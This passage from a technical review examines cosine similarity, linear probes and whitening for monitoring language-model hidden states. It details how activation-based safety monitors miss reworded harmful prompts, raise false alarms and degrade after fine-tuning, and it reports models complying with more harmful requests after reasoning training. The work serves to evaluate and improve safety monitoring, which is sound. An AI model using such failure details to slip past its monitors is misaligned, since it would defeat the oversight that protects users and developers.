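Jiang and colleagues tested the monitor on two sets of text prompts and two sets of prompts with images. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 across three models, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for GradSafe, the best of the other methods in their main comparison. None of those methods was a linear probe or a projection onto the same refusal direction, so the results don't show that cosine works better than either.

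*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retested HiddenDetect on five other kinds of harmful input. The last column of the table shows the share of harmful inputs it detected at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of safe inputs.

| Model | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.87 | 0.45 | 49% |
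| CogVLM | 0.94 | 0.89 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.68 | 0.34 | 9% |

An AUROC of 0.34 means the harmful inputs usually scored lower than the safe ones. Even in CogVLM, where the AUROC was high for every kind of input, the monitor missed half of the harmful inputs at a strict threshold. Using a different set of safe inputs lowered CogVLM's average AUROC and raised Qwen2.5-VL's, both to 0.82.

Liang and colleagues' own detector trains a linear classifier at each layer, then uses a second network to learn what the classifiers' outputs usually look like on safe inputs. Its average AUROC was above 0.99 with the first set of safe inputs and 0.97 to 0.98 with the second. AUROC fell to between 0.63 and 0.81 when they kept the second network but fed it HiddenDetect's cosines instead of the classifiers' outputs. But the classifiers had learned their own directions from 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs,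 so the gap may be due to better directions rather than to the switch from cosine.

### Trained probes on the same data

Mishra and colleagues compared monitors more broadly, on 2,248 reworded prompts. Some were harmful requests in innocent or persuasive language, and others were harmless requests that sounded alarming. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. The table shows medians across the 15 models. The monitors in all but the last two rows used the same 2,000 training examples per class, and the two that use hidden states took them from the end of the user's request.

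| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard (cosine) | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Classifier using text embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

On familiar kinds of prompt, all the monitors that use hidden states had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so a developer who tested only on these prompts would have seen no problem. The linear probe did much better than cosine on the reworded prompts, but no better than the model's own refusals. With only 100 examples per class, the probe's direction was almost identical to the difference between the class means (median cosine 0.999), so its advantage there must come from its choice of layer and how it computes the score.

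Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts (43.9%) when Mishra and colleagues moved it to the last token before the reply. But at that position, the score mostly tracked the model's decision to refuse. When one model refused a prompt and another answered it, each model's score tended to match what that model did. A monitor that tracks refusal can't catch a harmful request that the model shows no tendency to refuse, which is when a monitor is needed most. Part of the gain also came from refusals that a simple search for refusal phrases had counted as answers. A check of 135 replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful prompts found harmful help in only 13.

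*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a probe can find what cosine misses. The study used cosine similarity and linear probes on the same hidden states to identify which of 30 written characters a model was playing. Finding the nearest stored examples by cosine gave an AUROC of 0.77 in Llama, 0.56 in Qwen and 0.57 in Mistral, while linear probes reached 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80. Centring did not close the gap. Limiting the cosine to ten useful directions found by the probe raised its AUROC to 0.91, 0.66 and 0.71.

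Euclidean distance did about as badly as cosine, so ignoring vector length was not the main problem. Both measures count every coordinate, including many that are unrelated to the character. The gap was much smaller when the task was judging the sentiment of single sentences.

Cosines can still be good inputs to a trained classifier. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replaced each hidden state with its cosine similarities to 600 stored examples and trained a linear probe on them. The probe's AUROC for detecting unsafe replies was 0.949 on one dataset and 0.875 on another, compared with 0.965 and 0.886 for an ordinary probe. The comparison isn't exact, because the cosines used hidden states from every layer and the ordinary probe used only one. But it suggests that the cosines keep most of the information, and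 that training is needed to decide how to weight each one.

### Monitoring character traits

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or harmful intent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. Like many steering vectors, a persona vector is a difference between mean hidden states, here with and without the trait.

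Zhong and Li used a similar procedure for compliance. They wrote eight instructions that encourage compliance and eight that discourage it, and combined each with 15 questions. For each direction, they kept about 200 responses that GPT-4o rated as coherent and suitably high or low in compliance.

According to Wang's summary of the original work, Chen and colleagues projected hidden states onto these vectors to track a trait during use, predict how fine-tuning would change it, and flag training data likely to cause an unwanted change. The risk of a training example is better judged by how much its projection exceeds that of the model's own answer to the same prompt. A high projection alone isn't enough, because the model might have given an equally sycophantic answer anyway.

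Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the idea to persona drift, where a model gradually stops behaving like its usual assistant character. They prompted three models to play 275 roles, then subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the mean hidden state of the ordinary assistant to get a direction. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, projections onto this direction stayed near the assistant's usual range during coding and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked the model about its own nature.

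Drift is a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but it doesn't reliably detect harm. In a separate test, the projection of a model's first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, in absolute value, with how often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn. The projection therefore explained at most about a quarter of the variation (0.52² = 0.27). Two roles can also be equally far from the assistant but differ in how dangerous they are. In Lu and colleagues' example, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel.

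A regression on the text embedding of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's projection. A trained monitor might therefore detect much of the same drift without access to hidden states. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis both use projection for monitoring, so neither is evidence that cosine similarity would work as well.

### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

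Some harmless questions sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on a dataset that pairs such questions with harmful ones containing the same alarming words. On held-out types of question, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

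The probes did worse on prompts from another benchmark. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, 500 that only sound harmful and 9,400 ordinary ones. A monitor that flags 70%, 35% and 1% of these groups, respectively, raises 339 alarms, of which 70 are correct.

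Thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in Tsatsos's training benchmark caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other benchmark. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe meant to block 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. Another probe, at an earlier layer, separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts, which suggests it mostly detected topic.

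Those results concern probes, but Mishra and colleagues also tested the cosine monitor on harmful and harmless requests with the same misleading framing. At Latent Guard's published threshold, the share of harmful prompts it missed plus the share of harmless prompts it flagged totaled 78% to 96%, depending on the model. Random guessing would give a total of 100%, and Llama Guard 3's total was 50%.

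Training on harmless prompts that sound alarming reduces false alarms on similar prompts, but it can shift them to other kinds of harmless prompts. Mishra and colleagues' linear probe caught far more harmful prompts than the model refused when its threshold was set on harmless prompts that sound alarming. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with misleading framing, while the model refused 4% of them.

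### After further training

A stored direction may stop working when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Across all the updates, it fell by that much in 57% of cases for personal information probes and 8% for refusal probes.

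Tsatsos found much less damage. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to the chat and reasoning models trained from those bases. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82), yet AUROC on the original benchmark changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Duan's most stable probes, those for refusal, used the same benchmark, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

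The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. A probe's score depends only on the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, so a turn towards directions in which the prompts barely vary does little harm. The cosine between the old and new directions is therefore a poor test of whether a monitor still works. The cosine was also unstable without rescaling the coordinates, because a few very large ones dominated it. For one model, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos used.

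A probe's old threshold can stop working even when its AUROC is stable. In the base models, the same probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 38–68% in the reasoning models. Developers therefore need to recheck the false alarm rate after each update.

Repairing a monitor can take little work. Duan found that retraining the probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still in the hidden states. Realigning the new hidden states with the old ones, without new labels, repaired all 111 failed cases in a targeted test. Bakker and Louizos's angles held up better than ordinary probes after updates, and a probe trained on one model's angles also worked on a different model, with some loss of accuracy. This is an advantage of cosine similarity, which doesn't change under rotation. The developer only has to run the stored examples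 through the new model.

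## Do whitening and other corrections fix the problem?

Centring, whitening and similar corrections can repair some distortions in raw hidden states, but they often do little for trained text embeddings and sometimes make them worse. They use only the mean and the variances of a sample of vectors, so they can't identify which directions matter for a particular decision. A poor sample can also introduce new errors.

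### Five corrections and one pair of vectors

Every correction starts with a reference sample of vectors from the same model and layer. Let μ be the sample's mean, σᵢ the standard deviation of coordinate i, and C the covariance matrix. One can write C as UΛUᵀ, where the columns u₁, u₂ and so on of U are the principal directions and Λ holds their variances, from largest to smallest. The user corrects both vectors with one of these formulas and then computes their ordinary cosine:

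- Centring: x − μ
- Standardising: (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ for each coordinate i
- Removing the top k directions: y − (u₁ · y)u₁ − … − (u_k · y)u_k, where y = x − μ
- PCA whitening: Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − μ)
- ZCA whitening: U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − μ)

PCA whitening projects the vector onto each principal direction and divides by the standard deviation along it. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates the result back to the original axes. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, prefer ZCA because it moves the vectors as little as possible. The choice doesn't affect cosine similarity, because the two results differ only by a rotation. PCA whitening does make it easy to drop the directions with the least variance.

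Suppose the vectors have a mean of zero and two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Dividing the coordinates by their standard deviations, 10 and 1, gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The last column of the table shows the same calculation after rotating all the data by 45 degrees, which puts the direction of most variance between the two axes.

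| Correction | Cosine | Cosine with rotated data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Centring | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Standardising | 0 | 0.98 |
| Removing the top direction | −1 | −1 |
| PCA or ZCA whitening | 0 | 0 |

Centring does nothing here because there is no common offset. When an offset is the only distortion, as in the earlier example with cosines of 0.9 + 0.1c, centring recovers c. Standardising works only when the dominant directions line up with the coordinate axes. In the rotated data, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5, so standardising divides them by the same number and leaves the cosines unchanged. Removing the top direction turns a cosine of 0.98 into −1 because it discards the vectors' agreement on the first coordinate.

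These methods predate current language models. In *All-but-the-Top* (2018), Mu and Viswanath proposed centring word vectors and removing their top directions. Ono and colleagues object that this discards information and requires the user to choose k, the number of directions to remove, for each model. Su and colleagues applied whitening to sentence vectors in 2021, and also dropped low-variance directions to save storage and speed up searches.

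Full whitening also determines the angles that a training objective leaves arbitrary, as the causal inner product does for unembeddings. For example, two versions of a recommender that differ only by a rescaling have identical whitened cosines. These cosines may still be a poor measure of similarity.

### What equal variance costs

Whitening gives every direction the same weight, whether its variation comes from meaning or from noise. In a representation with 1,000 directions, for example, 100 might carry meaning with a variance of 100 each, while the other 900 carry noise with a variance of 1 each. Before whitening, two related texts that match exactly in the 100 directions and are independent in the rest have a typical cosine of 10,000/10,900, or 0.92. The cosines of unrelated texts have a standard deviation of 0.09, so the related pair's cosine is ten standard deviations above zero.

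After whitening, the 100 useful directions account for only a tenth of each vector's squared length. The related pair's cosine falls to 0.10 and the standard deviation for unrelated texts falls to 0.03, so the pair is just three standard deviations above zero. If the meaning were in the low-variance directions instead, whitening would help. We can't tell from the variances alone which is the case.

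Two common ways to limit the noise are to drop the directions with the least variance and to add a small constant, called a ridge, to every variance before dividing. Each brings back a setting that someone has to choose.

Whitening also needs a large enough reference sample. A covariance matrix from n vectors has a rank of at most n − 1 after centring, so any remaining directions have no measured variance and whitening is undefined there. In the extreme case, someone fits the whitening to n linearly independent vectors, ignores the directions with no variance, and compares those same n vectors. Every pair then has a cosine of exactly −1/(n − 1), regardless of what the texts are about. For 600 texts, every cosine is about −0.002 and carries no information about which texts are similar.

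Having more vectors than dimensions only partly solves this. If the true variance is the same in all d directions, the variances measured from a sample of n vectors will range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² times the true value, by a standard result on random matrices. With 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 vectors, that range is 0.25 to 2.25, so whitening would stretch some directions three times as much as others by chance alone. With 500,000 vectors, it would stretch the most affected direction only about 20% more than the least affected.

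Even a large sample can make whitening misleading if it differs from the data the tool will later compare. For example, if the reference texts are all English prose, the direction that separates prose from program code may show little variance. Whitening would then scale up that direction, and a tool that compared a mix of prose and code would give the difference between them far too much weight.

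### Bias findings that appear and vanish

Ono and colleagues ran the broadest test of how whitening affects cosine-based measurements. They whitened seven models, using up to 100,000 vectors from Wikipedia text for the transformers. The table shows the average cosine between random vectors before whitening, and how well cosine rankings agreed with human similarity ratings before and after. Two of the models are contrastively trained encoders from the SimCSE project.

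| Model | Average random cosine | Word pairs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
| SimCSE BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

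Whitening helped GPT-2 greatly and improved word similarity in all three ordinary language models, but it lowered the sentence scores of both contrastive encoders. Similarly, in Parupudi's test, removing top directions helped encoders with crowded vectors and slightly hurt those with well-spread ones. Ono and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia sample didn't suit the contrastive encoders. Alternatively, training may have given useful directions more variance, and whitening undid this.

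They then turned to the Word Embedding Association Test, which looks for social biases in word vectors. In one version, each flower and insect name gets a score:

score = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of flowers and insects, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. An offset that shifted and rescaled every cosine equally would not change it, because the subtraction removes the shift and the division removes the scaling. Whitening can therefore change the effect size only by correcting unequal variance or an offset that affects some words more than others.

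Across ten tests and seven models, whitening changed the statistical significance of 22 of the 70 results, with 12 losing significance and 10 gaining it. Many of the shifts were large, although a tiny change can be enough to cross a significance threshold. In 29 of the 70 cases, either the significance changed or the effect size moved by more than 0.5. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from tests of racial bias. On one of these tests, GloVe's effect size fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

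Most of these tests have no known right answer. The closest to controls are the two tests on pleasant and unpleasant objects, because people very reliably associate flowers and musical instruments with pleasantness. Whitening seems to have corrected the measurement in GPT-2, a raw language model, where the effect size for instruments and weapons went from −0.87, which wrongly associates weapons with pleasantness, to 1.05. But it seems to have damaged the measurement in SimCSE RoBERTa, a trained encoder, where the effect size for the same test fell from 1.47 to 0.15.

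For the transformers, Ono and colleagues also estimated the covariance from sentences but applied it to vectors for single words, each averaged over up to 20 contexts. Sentences may vary differently from words. Whitening brought the average cosine between random pairs close to zero, but they checked this on vectors from the same Wikipedia collection, where that result is almost guaranteed.

The amount of change was also hard to predict from the average cosine. RoBERTa's average was 0.954, and its results changed status on one test in ten. Word2vec's average was 0.059, and its results changed on three in ten. Ono and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected results. This seems wise, since a finding that depends on the correction needs other evidence.

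### A gain in data selection

Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, found a practical benefit from whitening. They selected 70,000 or 100,000 examples from a pool of 2 million to fine-tune a 16-billion-parameter language model. The selection program cycles through a set of target questions and picks the remaining training example with the highest cosine to each. The existing method RDS+ compares raw last-layer hidden states from Llama-2-7B. Shu and colleagues whitened those hidden states, using a covariance estimated from 500,000 examples, and kept 512 or 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of maths, knowledge, coding and reasoning.

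| Training data | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58% | 82.55% |
| Highest raw cosine (RDS+) | 82.60% | 82.28% |
| Highest whitened cosine | 83.96% | 83.86% |
| Entire pool of 2 million | 83.25% | 83.25% |

Raw cosine was no better than random selection, and whitening added 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Shu and colleagues reported whichever of the two dimension counts did better, which slightly overstates the gain. Still, each figure averages five runs, and the whitened method beat RDS+ on every benchmark at both sizes.

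It is less clear which part of the correction helped, because the whitened method centres the vectors, rescales them and drops at least three quarters of the dimensions. In a separate sweep from 128 to 4,096 dimensions, results peaked at 768, which is consistent with the concern that whitening every direction amplifies noise. A comparison with centring alone would have been useful, since centring is much simpler and needs far less data.

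A second method from the same study gained 0.7 to 1.0 points over RDS+ without whitening. It compresses the hidden states of 18 layers with random projections and joins them. Random projections roughly preserve cosines, so they leave the offset and the dominant directions in place. This method used a different encoder, Qwen3-8B, but Shu and colleagues found that changing the encoder alone made little difference to raw cosine selection. Raw last-layer cosine may therefore be missing some information from other layers.

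None of the four benchmarks measures safety. An obvious next step would be to whiten the hidden states that He and colleagues used to find harmful fine-tuning data. If text format accounts for much of the variance in those states, whitening might reduce the bias toward lists, but it would also amplify any direction with little variance.

Sometimes whitening hardly changes the results. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho, 2026) used existing datasets in which people had listed words or properties, and measured the cosine distance between successive text embeddings, mainly from a commercial model. It compared groups such as patients with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers, and reports that repeating the analysis with ZCA whitening made only minor differences to the results.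 Comparing groups within one encoder also helps, because a distortion that affects both groups equally cancels out.

### Testing the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch derived the causal inner product from assumptions about independent concepts. It is whitening with a different covariance, that of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, so it needs no reference texts. Its main prediction is that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions.

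The critique *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that this test is too easy to pass. It repeated a later experiment from the same research programme on concepts for which the geometry should have looked different. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random, unrelated objects also came out nearly perpendicular, as did concepts in a model with untrained unembeddings.

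This happens for the same reason as it does when whitening with too few examples. When a vocabulary has no more tokens than the model has dimensions, whitening makes all the token vectors nearly perpendicular, so any invented category scheme passes the test. Real vocabularies are much larger, but random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of only about 0.02, so vectors are still nearly perpendicular by default.

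Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept this point in *When Language Representations Interact* and look at the exceptions. They computed directions for the differences between eight European languages, such as English to French, in three models. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The larger overlaps followed known relationships between languages, which whitening alone would not produce. But related languages also share many spellings, and so perhaps some tokens. The pattern could come from shared vocabulary rather than a deeper representation of language families.

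A stronger test compares the real covariance with a fake one. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tried to carry concept directions from one language to another. The plain method finds the rotation Q that best aligns the two languages' vectors. The whitened method is

v_target = C_target^(1/2) Qᵀ C_source^(−1/2) v_source

where each C is the covariance of a set of unembeddings. For the control, they kept the variances in each C but replaced its principal directions with random ones. Over 17 models and four language pairs, the real version beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the randomised version did so in 51.0%.

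The true directions of the covariance evidently contributed nothing. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit of whitening to damping the high-variance directions, but a win rate of 50% means there was almost no benefit to explain. They also added a ridge of 0.1 to every variance. If most of the variances were much smaller than 0.1, both versions would have left the vectors nearly unchanged, and win rates near 50% would follow.

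Acharya and colleagues may have used the wrong transformation for the vectors they transported. In the theory, as Nguyen and Leng and Xiong restate it, unembeddings and hidden states need opposite transformations: C^(−1/2)u for an unembedding u and C^(1/2)h for a hidden state h. Acharya and colleagues apply C^(−1/2) to the source vector, but it is unclear which kind of vector that is. Their main account builds concept vectors from differences between last-layer hidden states, while an appendix describes computing them from the unembedding matrix. If the vectors were hidden states, the transformation enlarged the directions that the theory would shrink, and the null result doesn't count against the causal inner product.

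Their second finding may even support it. They measured how each hidden-state concept vector was distributed over the principal directions of the unembedding covariance. Starting from the highest-variance direction, they had to include directions covering an average of 93% of the total variance to capture half of a concept vector's squared length. For random vectors, the figure was 76%. Concept vectors therefore lay mostly in low-variance directions, more so than random vectors in 13 of 17 models. Differences between the unembeddings of the same word pairs leaned towards high-variance directions instead.

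The theory predicts this contrast. It requires the two transformed vectors for a concept to be the same, so C^(−1/2)u = C^(1/2)h, which gives

h = C⁻¹u

With variances of 100 and 1, an unembedding difference of (10, 1) corresponds to a hidden-state direction of (0.1, 1). The unembedding difference lies almost entirely in the high-variance direction, and the hidden-state direction lies almost entirely in the low-variance one. The match is only rough because Acharya and colleagues did not test the equation, and their concepts were simple word pairs rather than traits such as honesty.

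Their finding also gives no general reason to whiten hidden states. "Low variance" here refers to the unembeddings, whereas ordinary whitening uses the variance of the hidden states. Hidden states can vary a lot across texts along a direction in which the unembeddings vary little across the vocabulary.

Nguyen and Leng used the matrix that the theory prescribes for hidden states, and it barely changed their concept directions. They note that the unembedding variances in the Llama 2 models they examined were fairly even. Their formula also limits the effect, because the matrix only sets the weight of each hidden-state difference in an average and never rescales the directions of the differences.

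### A safety comparison from 600 hidden states

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base part of an argument about alignment on a whitened cosine. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning problems. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

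To explain this, they computed two directions at every layer. The safety direction s runs from compliant answers to refusals, and the reasoning direction r runs from incorrect solutions to correct ones. They compared the two with

whitened cosine = rᵀC⁻¹s / √( (rᵀC⁻¹r)(sᵀC⁻¹s) )

where C is the covariance of hidden states plus a ridge of 0.001. In the layers where they locate the decision to refuse, the result averaged about −0.13. They conclude that training for better reasoning pushes hidden states away from safe behaviour.

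The covariance comes from 600 hidden states, 300 for harmful prompts and 300 for harmless ones. Its rank is therefore at most 600, but the hidden states have 2,048 dimensions in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger. In at least about 71% and 83% of the directions, respectively, the sample has no variance, so the value of C comes entirely from the ridge. Inverting C multiplies any component in those directions by 1,000.

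Suppose the sample has a variance of 1 in each direction it covers, and 99% of r's squared length lies in those directions. With a ridge of 0.001, that 99% adds about 1 to rᵀC⁻¹r, while the remaining 1% adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If s is split similarly, the whitened cosine depends mainly on the small parts of r and s about which the sample contains no information. With a ridge of 0.1, the same 1% would add only 0.1, so the arbitrary choice of ridge could determine the result.

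Zhu and colleagues note that the ratio of C's largest to smallest variance stays below 400,000, which ensures that a computer can invert the matrix accurately. However, 600 examples may still be too few to estimate the matrix well. The sample also comes from the ends of prompts, whereas the two directions come from the ends of complete answers, so a sizeable part of each direction could easily fall outside what the prompts cover.

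Moving a hidden state along r changes its projection onto s by an amount proportional to the ordinary dot product r · s, and even an accurate whitened cosine can have the opposite sign. With variances of 100 and 1 again, the vectors r = (1, 1) and s = (1, −0.5) have a dot product of 0.5, so moving along r increases the projection onto s. Their ordinary cosine is 0.32, but their whitened cosine is −0.96.

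Zhu and colleagues also measured the movement directly, by projecting the change in hidden states after fine-tuning onto the safety direction. In the larger model, the projection fell in every layer they had singled out, by 7.08 on average. In the smaller model, it rose in some layers and fell in others, with an average change of −0.013, even though harmful answers had doubled in that model too. This measurement supports their explanation better for the larger model than for the smaller one.

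During fine-tuning, their remedy penalises the squared movement of hidden states along s, using the ordinary projection, so it doesn't rely on the whitened cosine. They report that this restored safety in both models and preserved performance on reasoning benchmarks. To check the claimed conflict between reasoning and safety, one could recompute the whitened cosine from tens of thousands of hidden states at the ends of answers, with several values of the ridge.

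### Which correction for which distortion?

The right correction depends on what is wrong with the vectors, and sometimes none is needed. Steering vectors built from differences, for example, don't need centring.

| Distortion | Correction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Common offset | Centring | A few extreme vectors can distort the mean |
| A few dominant coordinates | Standardising, or removing top directions | They may hold useful information |
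| Unequal variance over many directions | Whitening, without the smallest directions | It can amplify noise |
| Coordinates with arbitrary scales | Full whitening | It needs far more vectors than dimensions |

Any correction also makes old thresholds useless. In the example with 900 noisy directions, whitening lowered the score of a closely matching pair from 0.92 to 0.10, so a deduplication program that kept its threshold of 0.9 would stop finding duplicates. The user has to choose a new threshold from labelled pairs, and do so again after changing the reference sample or the ridge.

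Variance is a poor guide to importance, which is why these corrections can't be relied on to separate a claim from its denial, or a person's stance from their choice of words. Whitening enlarges a "not" direction if it happens to vary little, together with every other direction that varies little. Labels can supply what the variances lack. Blair and colleagues' map from participants' votes is one example, and a linear probe is another. If harmful and harmless prompts have hidden states with the same bell-shaped spread C, the best linear monitor projects onto

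C⁻¹ (mean of harmful − mean of harmless)

This is whitening plus one labelled direction, and the labels are what tie the score to harm.

Corrections applied to finished vectors can't add information the vectors lack. If pooling or the encoder gives two different texts the same vector, every formula above will still give them identical vectors. The covariance of hidden states describes how they vary at one layer, but not how later layers respond to a change. Two steering vectors can have a whitened cosine of 0 and still produce the same behaviour, so finding out what they do requires running the model.
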